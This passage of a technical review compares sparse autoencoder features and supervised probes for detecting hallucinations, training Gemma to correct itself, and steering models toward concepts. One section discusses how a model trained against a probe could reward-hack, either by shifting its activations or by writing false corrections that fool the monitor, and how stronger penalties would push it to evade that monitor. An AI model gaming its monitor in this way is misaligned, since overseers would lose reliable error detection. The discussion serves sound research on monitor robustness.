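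Another of their tests suggests that sparsity itself can reduce accuracy. In Llama 3.2 1B, RAGLens did better when it used the encoder's values from before the step that sets most of them to zero. On the meeting summaries, accuracy averaged over the two classes was 69% with these values and 56% with the sparse ones. Before that step, each value is a linear function of the raw activation, so the better version of the detector used about a thousand fixed directions rather than a few active features.

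HalluSAE reports exact numbers for its comparison, but the detectors didn't all receive the same inputs. All three detectors in the table used Gemma 2 9B, with the same labels and test sets.

| Detector | Input | AUROC, HaluEval | AUROC, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | Raw activations, layer 35 | 0.791 | 0.643 |
| HaloScope, with a small neural network | Raw activations, six layers between 30 and 40 | 0.844 | 0.789 |
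| HalluSAE | 100 SAE features, layers 23 to 35 | 0.929 | 0.804 |

Unlike the two raw baselines, HalluSAE could use layers 23 to 29. When Chen and colleagues restricted it to layers 29 to 41, its HaluEval score fell to 0.88, so the choice of layers may explain more than half of its lead over HaloScope. On TriviaQA, its lead was only 0.015 even without this restriction.

### A readable reason for an alarm

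When accuracy is equal, the main argument for sparse features over a single linear probe is that a reviewer can find out why the detector flagged a reply, whereas the probe gives only a score. In RAGLens, the score is a sum of separate contributions, so a reviewer can list the features that contributed most and see where in the reply they were active. One important feature in Llama 3.1 8B is active on specific numbers and times that the document doesn't support, such as a person's age. Another is active on prominent words taken from the document and lowers the score. HalluSAE has features for particular mistakes, including one associated with swapping Tesla for Edison. A developer could use such features to send suspicious numbers to one kind of check and suspicious names to another, or to notice that the detector relies on something irrelevant.

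Some of this benefit doesn't require an SAE. Xiong and colleagues gave RAGLens's alarms back to Llama 2 7B and asked it to revise 450 replies. The model corrected 29 hallucinated replies when given only a warning, and 36 when the warning also pointed to the suspicious words. A token-level probe like that of Obeso and colleagues can point to suspicious words too. A person also can't read a sum of 1,000 curves in full, even if most of an alarm comes from a few of them.

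A feature's description can also mislead someone who wants to act on it. GPT-5 wrote the description of the feature for unsupported numbers after seeing 24 examples. Xiong and colleagues clamped this feature in a reply that had reached the words "at the age of", where the document gave no age. The model wrote "25" with the feature at zero and "an unspecified age" with it at a high value, the opposite of what a developer might expect from the description. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the feature reflects the model's awareness that a detail may be invented. If so, the feature works well for detecting invented details, but removing it would take away a signal that helps the model avoid them.

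## Reducing invented facts

Stopping the model whenever a detector flags an invented fact, as Obeso and colleagues tried, also loses many correct answers. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) instead used probes to train a model to correct itself. They report 58% fewer hallucinations in Gemma 3 12B. They all work at Goodfire, which built the Rakuten detector.

The "features" in the title are the outputs of supervised probes on raw activations, and the method doesn't use an SAE. The study therefore shows what a developer can achieve with a great many labels, but it doesn't compare probes with sparse features.

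### Four probes

The method is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several attempts at a task, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The training run needed nearly 12 million scores, far too many to check each attempt with a web search. Prasad and colleagues therefore ran fewer searches and trained probes to predict their results.

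They used the prompts that Obeso and colleagues wrote to elicit specific facts, with about 20,000 for training, 1,024 for validation and 999 for the final test. Gemma wrote four replies to each training and validation prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, marked every checkable claim and looked it up on the web in two separate runs. If the runs disagreed, the claim counted as having insufficient information. This produced about 5 million labelled claims, of which 65% were supported, 23% were unsupported and 12% had insufficient information. Only unsupported claims counted as hallucinations, whereas Obeso and colleagues also counted claims with insufficient information.

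Gemma then had to keep, correct or retract each unsupported claim. It kept 39% of them. According to Gemini's grades, only 15% of its attempted corrections fixed the error, while 69% of its retractions succeeded. These grades became the training data for two of the four probes.

| Probe | What it predicts | Design | Training labels | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Whether a token belongs to the same claim as the token before it | Four-layer transformer on activations from layer 20 | Claim boundaries in the training replies | 0.88 |
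| Classification | Whether a claim is unsupported | Attention probe with 16 heads, layers 20 and 30 | About 4.7 million claims | 0.94 |
| Correction | Whether a correction fixed the error | Attention probe with 32 heads, layer 20 | 489,260 graded corrections | 0.88 |
| Retraction | Whether a retraction withdrew the right thing | Attention probe with 8 heads, layers 20 and 30 | 138,498 graded retractions | 0.88 |

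None of these is a linear probe. The classification probe has about 16 million weights, while a linear probe on one layer of Gemma 3 12B would have fewer than 4,000. Prasad and colleagues describe their probes as having very low expressivity, which is true compared with a 12-billion-parameter model.

### From an alarm to a reward

In each round of training, the model writes replies, and the first two probes flag claims with a hallucination score of at least 0.7. For each flagged claim, the model makes 32 attempts at a correction or retraction in a separate context. The other two probes score the attempts, and training favours attempts that score above that claim's average.

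The untrained Gemma first screens the attempts. An unreadable or overlong one gets a reward of −0.2, and one that is too vague, or that doesn't do what it set out to do, gets zero. The rest receive

$$R_{\text{correct}} = \mathrm{clip}(p_{\text{fixed}}), \qquad R_{\text{retract}} = 0.65\cdot \mathrm{clip}(p_{\text{retracted}}-\lambda),$$

where $p$ is the probability from the relevant probe and "clip" keeps the value between 0.1 and 0.95. Corrections that lack enough specific information can earn at most 0.65.

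Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so without the term $\lambda$ the model might learn to retract everything. After each round, the training procedure updates it:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + 0.2\,(\hat r - 0.4),$$

where $\hat r$ is the share of attempts that were retractions. If this share exceeds 40%, $\lambda$ rises and retractions earn less.

When a user sends a prompt, the system can generate 32 candidate responses to each flagged claim. It finds the most common action among them (keep, correct or retract) and picks the candidate with the highest probe score for that action. It then inserts that candidate after the claim and lets the model continue. In one example Prasad and colleagues chose by hand, the model calls Babe Ruth a 12-time World Series champion, interrupts itself with "actually, let me check that", and says he won seven.

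The false statement stays in the reply, but the evaluation counts the error as resolved because the model later corrects or withdraws it. This may be fine for someone reading the whole answer, but it's less useful if a program extracts facts from the text.

The model also receives no reward for keeping a claim, even a true one. Prasad and colleagues trained the correction and retraction probes only on responses to unsupported claims. After training, the model changed or withdrew almost every true claim that the classification probe had wrongly flagged.

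### Where the 58% comes from

The reduction has three parts, each given as a percentage of the untrained model's hallucinations. The table compares the full system with versions that lack some of its components. Each direct effect in the second and third rows is the total minus the other parts.

| System | Changed model | Effect on later text | Direct corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model, corrections in the reply, best of 32 | 10 | 35 | 12.5 | 58 |
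| Trained model, corrections kept outside the reply | 10 | 0 | About 21 | 31 |
| Untrained model with the probes, corrections in the reply | 0 | About 25 | About 6 | About 31 |
| Model fine-tuned on graded examples, corrections in the reply | About 0 | 33 | 8 | 39 |
| Model fine-tuned on graded examples, corrections outside the reply | About 0 | 0 | 11 | 10 |

More than half of the reduction in invented facts doesn't require reinforcement learning. Running the first two probes on the original Gemma and inserting the model's own corrections gives a reduction of about 31%. Reinforcement learning adds roughly 27 percentage points. Sampling 32 candidates instead of one contributes only a little.

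If the developer deploys the trained model without the probes, only the first 10 points remain. These are a side effect, because the training rewarded corrections, not the original replies.

The largest part of the reduction comes from the effect of corrections on later text. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a blog post about the same work, suggests that an early correction stops the model from building on its mistake and may also make it more careful in general. Prasad and colleagues don't separate these two explanations. One test would be to insert "actually, let me check that" without a correction, or at random places. If hallucinations fell just as much, the probes' accuracy would matter less than the interruption.

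The 12.5 points from direct corrections are a net figure. After the first two effects, about 55% of the original hallucinations remain. The probes catch 56% of those, and the model fixes or properly retracts 58% of the ones caught, which removes about 18 points. But the probes' precision is 85%, so 15 of every 100 flags are on true claims. If every true claim that the model wrongly changes counts as a new error, these false alarms add back more than 5 points, which leaves almost exactly the reported 12.5. Better precision would therefore noticeably improve the result even if the model became no better at correcting errors.

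The last two rows show results from a test of whether reinforcement learning was necessary. Prasad and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma to imitate examples from the data they had used to train the correction and retraction probes. This helped a little when the corrections appeared in the reply, but it didn't reduce hallucinations in the model's original text. They evaluated the fine-tuned model with only one random seed and tried only two learning rates, so another rate might have worked better than either.

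The probes cost less than using Gemini with web search as the reward. Prasad and colleagues estimate that 300 steps with Gemini would have cost at least $344,000, while the probes cost $3,818 in computing. (Goodfire's post gives roughly $2,500 for the whole run of about 360 steps.) The probe figures leave out the cost of labelling. Checking 5 million claims twice in batches of ten and grading about 660,000 corrections and retractions takes about 1.65 million requests, or about $58,000 at the same search price. With labelling included, Gemini would cost about 6 times as much as the probes on a first run, rather than about 90 times, though later runs could reuse the probes.

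### Why the probes read a frozen copy

A probe that detects errors accurately can still be a bad reward. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford student project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic puzzles. A linear probe identified correct solutions almost perfectly, but the model's performance collapsed when they added the probe to the reward.

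The general problem is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. A model can earn a reward that it doesn't deserve in two ways. Suppose it has weights $\theta$ and writes a text $y$. If a probe $g$ reads the activations of the model in training, the reward is

$$R = g\big(h_\theta(y)\big).$$

Training can raise this by improving the text, but it can also change the activations $h_\theta$ so that the same false text gets a higher score. Prasad and colleagues prevent the second outcome by running the text through a frozen copy of the original model, with weights $\theta_0$:

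$$R = g\big(h_{\theta_0}(y)\big).$$

The model can now affect its reward only through the words it writes, but it can still learn to write false corrections that the probe scores as true. The frozen copy doesn't prevent this, and neither do the checks for readability and substance, since a false correction can be clear and specific.

The final grades suggest this didn't happen on a large scale. Gemini checked the corrections with web search, and the share it judged successful rose during training. But Gemini also supplied the probes' training labels, using the same prompts and tools. If it consistently accepts some kind of false claim, the probes will learn to reward that claim and the evaluation will count it as a success. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand, but they don't say how many of Gemini's labels they found wrong. They also acknowledge that longer training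 might teach the model to fool the probes.

The quality of the reward matters. In an earlier version of the project, the team used Gemma's own written judgements as the reward, and the model hallucinated more after training. When the probes were used only to choose among 256 candidates from the untrained model, their choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than the responses Gemma rated highest on a scale from 1 to 10. Gemma's activations evidently contain information about the quality of a correction that its stated ratings don't reflect.

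The probes seem to work about as well on the trained model as on the original. In one test with a single seed, the correction and retraction probes chose equally good candidates whether they used activations from the original model or the trained one. In the results table, the probes that find hallucinations caught about 62% of hallucinations in the original model's replies and 61% in the trained model's, while precision fell from roughly 90% to 88%.

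That is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep using the monitor after training. However, these two probes were used only to select which claims the model had to revisit, and the model received no reward for evading them. Penalising the model for every alarm would create much stronger training pressure to evade the monitor, and this result doesn't show that the monitor would still work under those conditions.

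A commenter in the forum thread *goodfire and training on interpretability* makes the broader objection that selection pressure moves into the parts of a model that people don't understand. The nearly constant recall is some evidence against this for this run, but the kinds of error that the probes miss could still have changed. A detector not used in training would be a better check. No independent group appears to have replicated the study, so both the 58% figure and the evidence that the probes still worked after training come from the company that developed the method.

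SAE features can fail as rewards too. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* reports a test of a reward built from SAE features on a model that controls a robot in simulation. The selected actions scored much higher on this reward, but the robot didn't succeed more often, even though the features were related to the task and its outcome. A robot policy is too different from a language model for this result to predict what would happen with invented facts.

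### Tests for side effects

A model can reduce its hallucinations by making fewer claims. The trained Gemma's ordinary replies averaged 63.4 checkable claims, close to the 63.6 before training, but the average fell to 59.1 when the text included corrections. The original replies contained about 17.5 false claims each, so the four or five missing claims could account for a fair part of the improvement if most of them would have been false.

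On ten standard benchmarks, nine scores changed by no more than a point. The tenth, on a broad knowledge test called MMLU, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. These results are weaker evidence than they look, because even before this training the model scored far below Google's published figures on the same tests, with 23.3 instead of 83.8 on mathematics. Prasad and colleagues suggest that differences in prompting and answer extraction may explain the gap. A test that misses most of a model's correct answers could also miss some of the damage from training.

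Training shifted the model's word predictions 24 to 31% more on unsupported claims than on supported ones. This suggests that the changes were partly targeted, although the shift varied widely between replies.

Finally, Gemini compared 999 pairs of replies from the original and trained models, without inserted corrections, and preferred the trained model's reply 50.9% of the time. Gemini was told to consider accuracy, so one might expect a model with 10% fewer hallucinations to win more clearly. Prasad and colleagues don't report the same comparison for the full system, which inserts corrections and, by the published rates, flags about six claims per reply. That comparison would matter more to a developer who plans to show users the corrections.

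Inserted corrections can also derail a reply. When asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real court case, the model wrongly said it had never heard of the case, then kept discussing it and retracting what it had said. Prasad and colleagues found this kind of behaviour in about 3% of replies.

### Steering SAE features in medical answers

A small hackathon project tried to reduce hallucinations using SAE features, without changing the model's weights. The participants used Goodfire's SAE for layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model multiple-choice medical questions, each with a student's answer, and asked whether the answer was right. The model often invented a justification for the wrong verdict.

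They first trained several classifiers on the strengths of SAE features, using 1,623 labelled questions split evenly between two classes. The classifiers were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One of the features they relied on had the description "The model should not recommend technological or medical interventions". Steering with this feature only made hallucinations more common.

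Another feature, described as "Medical imaging techniques and procedures", produced the project's reported result. At a steering strength of about 0.2, hallucinations fell by almost 6% from a baseline of 26%, but at some lower strengths they rose to as much as 75%.

It isn't clear whether the fall was 6 percentage points or 6% of the baseline, which would be about 1.6 points. If the steering test used the project's 406 held-out questions, chance could easily produce the smaller change. Even a 6-point fall would be only about twice the standard error of a comparison between two independent samples of that size. The participants also tried several steering strengths and reported the best, which makes a lucky result more likely. The feature's description doesn't explain why it should help, and the project didn't measure what else the steering changed.

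The same team searched for features that distinguish known diseases from unknown ones, as Ferrando and colleagues had done with films and athletes. Some features had descriptions that sounded relevant, such as "The assistant needs clarification or lacks sufficient information", but none was active almost exclusively on questions the model couldn't answer. The team suspected that a larger model has partial knowledge of many diseases, so two questions per disease can't cleanly sort them into known and unknown. It reports no steering results for these features, though they seem a more natural choice than medical imaging.

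### What would make a fair comparison

The two headline numbers, 58% and almost 6%, measure different things.

| | Training with probes | Steering an SAE feature |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Task | Long replies to requests for facts | Judging a student's multiple-choice answer |
| Unit | False claims per reply | Share of questions with a hallucination |
| An error counts as removed if | The model never makes it, or makes it and then corrects or withdraws it | The model answers without it |
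| Labels | About 5 million claims and 660,000 graded responses | 1,623 questions for the classifiers |
| Change to the system | New weights, four probes and text inserted into replies | One feature's strength |

Even on the same task, the two systems would differ in several ways. The first uses probes to decide where to act and then acts by writing text, while the second acts directly on activations and has no detector to decide when. If the first did better, the cause could be the probes, the labels, the training or the chance for the model to check its answer.

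A fair comparison of supervised probes and SAE features would use the same model, prompts and layer, with a good SAE for that layer. To test detection, a developer would keep Prasad and colleagues' correction procedure and replace only the classification probe with one trained on SAE features using the same labels. Making the same replacement in the reward would show whether SAE features can also guide training.

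Steering needs a separate comparison, without training the model or inserting text. One version would steer with an SAE feature, another with the difference between mean activations on supported and unsupported claims, and a third with a random direction. The same detector would determine where each version steers. The developer would choose features and strengths on validation prompts, then run each version once on the test set.

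Researchers should report how many true claims each system keeps as well as how many false ones it removes, because a model can avoid hallucinations by not answering. The grader should be a different model from the one that labelled the training data, and people should check a sample of its decisions. Prasad and colleagues' untrained model with probes and inserted corrections would make a useful baseline, because it achieves about 31% without any change to its weights.

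## Making a model write about a chosen concept

Nobody has fairly compared probes and SAE features as ways of reducing invented facts, but a large comparison exists for the simpler task of making a model bring a chosen concept into its replies. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested about a dozen methods on 500 concepts at each of four layers. SAE features did badly, and telling the model in the prompt to include the concept worked better than any edit to its activations. Several groups have since replied that SAE features steer much better if someone picks the right ones, but a developer who has already decided on a concept may have only one or two features to pick from.

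### The AxBench tests

AxBench's concepts are Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope features in two layers each of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. This helps the SAEs because every concept comes with a feature that supposedly represents it, which a developer can't count on. It also hurts them because, if a description is wrong, AxBench tests the feature on a concept it doesn't represent, while the supervised methods learn from texts written to fit the description. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions tend to be about single words and miss abstract ideas, and that this partly explains the SAEs' poor results.

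For each concept, GPT-4o-mini answered 72 instructions and included the concept in its replies, which are the positive training examples. The 72 negative examples are ordinary replies from the Gemma model. Each example cost less than $0.00006, so the labels for one concept cost under a cent.

The detection task uses about 72 more texts per concept. Some are hard negatives, which GPT-4o-mini wrote using a related word in a different sense. For a concept about banking, one might mention a river bank. Each method scores the tokens of a text, and the benchmark combines the token scores and computes an AUROC.

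Supervised classifiers can do well here partly by recognising which model wrote the text, because GPT-4o-mini wrote all the positive training examples and Gemma wrote all the negative ones. This advantage wouldn't help in practice, and the hard negatives limit it, since GPT-4o-mini wrote those too. Still, a classifier that only counted words had an average AUROC of 0.914, which Wu and colleagues attribute to statistical biases in the generated text.

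In the steering task, Gemma answers ten everyday instructions that have nothing to do with the concept, while the method adds its direction to the activation of every token. The benchmark tries 14 strengths. For each method and concept, it uses five of the instructions to choose the best strength and the other five to measure the result. A language model then rates every reply 0, 1 or 2 on whether it includes the concept ($C$), whether it answers the instruction ($I$) and whether it is fluent ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

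$$S = \frac{3}{\frac1C+\frac1I+\frac1F}, \qquad S=0 \text{ if any rating is } 0 .$$

Jørgensen and Hansen published some rated replies from their AxBench experiments. One feature made Gemma write about China. When asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model recommended the Forbidden City and the Great Wall. The judge gave this reply 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for the instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it was 0, whereas an ordinary average would be 1. Another feature was about alcohol. When asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model answered correctly and then added a reminder to drink responsibly. The ratings were 2, 2 and 1, so the overall score was $3/(0.5+0.5+1) = 1.5$.

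A reply can only score 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2, so the average of 0.165 for SAE features means that at least 83% of the replies scored zero.

### Good detectors that steer badly

The table gives averages over the four layers. LoReFT is a fine-tuning method that trains a small edit to the activations instead of changing the weights.

| Method | Needed for each concept | Detection, AUROC | Steering, 0 to 2 |
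|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A description | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 72 positive examples | Not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA | 72 positive examples | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 144 labelled examples | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 144 labelled examples | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by description | A description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labels | 144 labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
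| Linear probe | 144 labelled examples | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Full fine-tuning scored 0.676 on steering, but Wu and colleagues tried it only on the smaller model and 20 concepts per layer.

The linear probe and the difference in means detected concepts equally well, but the probe's steering score was less than half that of the difference in means. Sadeghi and Becker found the same pattern for truthfulness, and the geometry of reading and writing directions predicts it.

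The two SAE rows show the same thing. Wu and colleagues used the training labels to find the feature whose activity best separated the two classes. This raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. A developer who ranks features by how well they detect a behaviour therefore learns very little about which one would control it.

SAE features were also weak detectors of rare concepts. When Wu and colleagues added 3,600 texts without the concept, so that about 1% of the texts contained it, the F1 score of the features chosen by description fell from 0.765 to 0.281 at layer 10 of the smaller model. The F1 score of the difference-in-means method fell from 0.918 to 0.711.

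Difference in means steered better than SAE features, but the advantage was modest for a method that needs labels, and its size depended on the layer. In the larger model, difference in means scored 0.322 against 0.191 at layer 20, but only 0.158 against 0.140 at layer 31. Its win rate against the SAE feature across concepts was 58.7%, counting ties as half a win.

Prompting improved most with model size, from about 0.7 in Gemma 2 2B to 1.07 in the 9B version. It needs no labels and no access to activations, so it is the baseline for judging any steering method. However, users can sometimes get a model to ignore its instructions, which is one reason to want an alternative.

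### ReFT-r1

Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, short for rank-1 representation fine-tuning, which was the only method to do well on both tasks by means of a single direction. It trains one vector $w$ to read and write at once. For each token of a training text, it computes a detection score $a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_i\cdot w)$. It averages the $k$ highest scores to get $\bar a$ and adds that much of the direction to every token:

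$$h_i' = h_i + \bar a\, w .$$

Training then adjusts $w$ to minimise

$$-\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i\,\notin\,\text{top }k} |a_i| ,$$

where $x$ is the instruction and $y$ the reply that contains the concept. The first part rewards a direction that makes the model likely to write such replies. The second discourages the detector from responding to tokens outside the top $k$.

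Unlike an ordinary probe or a difference in means, ReFT-r1 learns its direction using that direction's effect on the model's output, which probably explains most of its lead in steering. It takes more compute than subtracting two averages because training has to pass gradients through the model for every new concept.

Training on the output alone wasn't enough to steer well. Another tested method, which learned a vector only by making the positive replies more likely, had the lowest steering score, 0.026. Its vector, unlike the others, didn't have a fixed length, so the benchmark's procedure for setting strengths may have suited it badly.

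### Features that respond and features that produce

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that people had been choosing features on the wrong evidence, because a feature's description usually shows what it responds to, not what it makes the model write. They distinguish input features, which mainly track the text being read, from output features, which mainly push the model towards particular words.

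One input feature, at layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model, is active on the word "primary". Steering with it at moderate strength had no visible effect on the topic. At high strength, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". Steering with an output feature at layer 22 made the model mention hair in a sentence about a girl in a crowd.

To tell the two apart without labels, Arad and colleagues first multiply a feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its last activation into word scores. This gives the 20 tokens that the direction favours most. They then run the model on a neutral opening, "In my experience,", with the feature turned up strongly, and look at which of the 20 tokens now ranks highest among the model's predictions. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$, and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, they compute

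$$P = \left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p , \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}} .$$

The *output score* $S_{\text{out}}$ is high if turning a feature up makes the model likely to write the words that the feature's direction promotes. The hair feature scored 0.808 and the "primary" feature 0.000005. High scores were rare in the first half of the layers and common in the last third. Few features had both high input and high output scores. Removing features that scored below 0.01 eliminated about 60% of them.

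Arad and colleagues then applied the filter to AxBench's concepts in Gemma 2 9B and reported a two- to threefold improvement.

| SAE features included | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All, as Wu and colleagues measured them | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, as Arad and colleagues measured them | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

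In the second row, Arad and colleagues' scores before any filtering are much higher than Wu and colleagues', perhaps because they sampled different instructions or because the judge is unstable. Their strictest filter improved on their own unfiltered score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. They took the supervised methods' scores from AxBench without rerunning those methods, so an easier set of instructions would have raised only the SAE scores.

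The filter also changes which concepts the average includes. AxBench pairs each concept with one feature, so dropping a feature drops its concept. The 0.546 averages only the concepts whose features passed, while ReFT-r1's 0.630 at the same layer averages all 500. The remaining concepts may be easier for every method, since a direction that strongly favours a few words probably has a concrete topic, like hair. Scoring the difference in means on only those concepts would have shown whether they are easier, and the data for it already existed.

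Two later groups tested the output score and got conflicting results. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model run small experiments on each feature and judge from the findings whether the feature could steer. On 500 AxBench concepts in Gemma 2 2B, choosing features this way beat using all of them by 23.2%, averaged over every possible strictness of the filter. It beat choosing by output score by 30.5%. These results imply that filtering by output score did about 6% worse than not filtering.

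In the same study, Liu and colleagues described what each of 250 features responds to and what it promotes. Both descriptions passed the study's tests for 215 features, and in 70.7% of those, the two descriptions had different meanings. A feature that responds to tourism promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Puglia, which a developer who wants text about tourism might still accept. A feature that responds to the word "progress" promotes British spellings and words like "whilst".

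### Does an interpretable feature steer better?

The other group found that the output score does help. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs of five designs on three models and scored each SAE for interpretability and steering. To score interpretability, they had a language model describe features from examples and then predict which new texts would activate them. To score steering, they used AxBench's procedure on 100 features from each SAE.

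They compared the two rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of SAE pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was 0.298, so, ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE of a pair was better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs ($\tau$ = 0.54) and disappeared among the least sparse.

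This comparison is between whole SAEs. It may help someone choose which SAE to download, but it doesn't test whether features with better descriptions are better for steering than other features in the same SAE.

Wang and colleagues then tried to pick out the features that steer well. They measure how spread out the model's top predictions are,

$$C_k = -\frac1k\sum_{j\in\text{top }k}\log p_j ,$$

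turn up a feature, and record how much $C_k$ changes in either direction. Features with a large change have a strong effect on what the model writes next. In the preprint of the paper, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the resulting steering scores.

| Model | All features | Chosen by output score | Chosen by change in $C_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
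| Gemma 2 9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

The paper reports an average improvement of 52.5% over the output score, though the averages in the table differ by only 13 to 41%. The method also had an advantage because Wang and colleagues sorted the features into tiers by the size of the change, measured how well different subsets steered, and kept the best subset for each SAE. As with the output score, discarding a feature also discards the concept it represents.

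After this selection, an SAE's interpretability no longer predicted how well it steered. The preprint measured each SAE's percentage gain, which disadvantages SAEs that steered well before selection. The published version compares interpretability with the steering score after selection and still finds a $\tau$ of about zero. Some strong steering features are evidently ones that nobody can describe well, so they don't help someone looking for a particular concept.

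### A label that holds only at some strengths

Even a feature that steers as described at one strength may do something else at another. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature in the small model Qwen3 1.7B that is most active when the model says it is only an AI. At the highest steering strength, none of the model's replies to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer, compared with 87.5% without steering, even though the feature's obvious label, "AI self-disclaimer", would suggest an increase. At half that strength, the model wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of those replies were fully coherent.

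A similar feature in Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner example. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen turned it down, a collective "we" replaced the disclaimers, and the text stayed fluent. They conclude that such a label describes when a feature is active, not what the feature causes.

They don't show that this is common. They looked for coherent switches in the 50 Qwen features most associated with how the model talks about itself, and found no others. They think this search was uninformative, because at the steering strengths that changed the model's voice, its text was already becoming incoherent.

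Automatic checks for repetition and reply length missed the breakdown at some settings where the variety of the model's vocabulary had dropped to a third of normal. AxBench's fluency rating should catch some of these cases, but a simple repetition filter may not.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also turned down three Qwen features at once, each of which had seemed harmless to turn down alone. Recipes and instructions for changing a tyre lost their content and filled up with placeholders. This happened in 7 of 72 replies, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they pushed equally hard along random directions. Testing features one at a time therefore doesn't guarantee that a combination is safe.

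### Choosing features with Stack Exchange tags

In *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*, a reply to AxBench, Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that Neuronpedia's descriptions were the main weakness. They replaced the descriptions with users' tags from 11 Stack Exchange sites, on subjects from cooking to law.

A feature counts as detecting a tag in a post if it is active on more than a share $\tau$ of the post's tokens. For each pair of a feature and a tag, Jørgensen and Hansen count true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN) and compute

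$$F_1^c = \max_\tau \frac{2\,\mathrm{TP}}{2\,\mathrm{TP} + \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}\,\mathrm{FP} + \mathrm{FN}} .$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag, and $\pi_0$ is a reference value, fixed at 0.001, that makes scores comparable between common and rare tags. At this value, a false positive for a tag on 1% of posts counts about ten times as much as a false negative, so features that are rarely active on the wrong topic score higher.

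After discarding rare tags, they removed features with an output score below 0.001 and kept the 50 best pairs. They clamped each feature at 20 different strengths while Gemma 2 9B answered 20 instructions, and used cross-validation to choose a strength for each pair. They tuned the pipeline on seven of the sites at layer 32, then ran it on layer 17 and the other four sites without further tuning.

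On several sites, the selected features steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA reference, which scored around 0.6 on this model. Random features with their Neuronpedia descriptions did about as badly as Wu and colleagues had found, so the improvement doesn't come from a more lenient test. Prompting remained ahead. It also improved, probably because a tag like "baseball" is easier to follow than a typical Neuronpedia description. On the concept rating alone, SAE features nearly caught up with prompting, so most of the remaining gap must be in fluency and in answering the question, as with the visitor to Alabama whom the model directed to Beijing. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage", which they think makes it less useful in production.

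Leaving out the output score made little difference. This is somewhat at odds with AxBench, where using labels to choose features didn't improve steering at all. One likely reason for the difference is that Wu and colleagues looked for the best feature for each given concept, however poor it was, while Jørgensen and Hansen looked for the best matches anywhere and kept only those.

The method also didn't produce good steering in Llama 3.1 8B with a public collection of SAEs for that model.

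The judge made some errors that lowered the SAEs' scores. It gave a concept rating of 0 when a feature for training made the model fill a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy", and when a feature for Spain made the model write a code comment in Spanish. In a small trial, Danish students gave some replies higher ratings than the automatic judge did, but the trial showed no clear sign that the judge favoured one method over another.

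### Do SAEs outperform simple baselines?

The title is true only in a narrow sense. SAE features scored lower than prompting, the simplest baseline, and roughly the same as LoRA. They scored well above the figures AxBench reports for the difference in means and the linear probe, but AxBench measured those on different concepts.

AxBench fixes its concepts in advance, whereas the Stack Exchange pipeline selects concepts that its features handle well, which can inflate its average score. For example, a method that scores 1 on 50 of 500 fixed concepts and 0 on the rest averages 0.1, but testing it only on those 50 would give an average of 1. Jørgensen and Hansen didn't select on the steering score, so the effect is weaker in their case. Prompting also scored higher when they gave it the same tags, and LoRA and the difference in means might have improved too if anyone had trained them on those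 concepts.

The pipeline also had labels, so the usual excuse for comparing SAEs with supervised methods on unequal terms does not apply. One could compute a difference in means from the same tagged posts with almost no extra work.

Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench uses one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for every concept. The two studies therefore differ less in how they tune the strength than it seems, and the main difference is how much data they use to choose it. If a good strength succeeds on one reply in six, all five of AxBench's selection replies will score zero 40% of the time, making the choice close to random. With 15 replies, as in the cross-validation, this happens only 6% of the time. Better tuning could therefore help any weak steering method, including the difference in means.

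Even so, the result is useful because it shows that some SAE features can steer a model, controlling the concept they detect about as well as a small fine-tuned adapter would.

### When the concept is already decided

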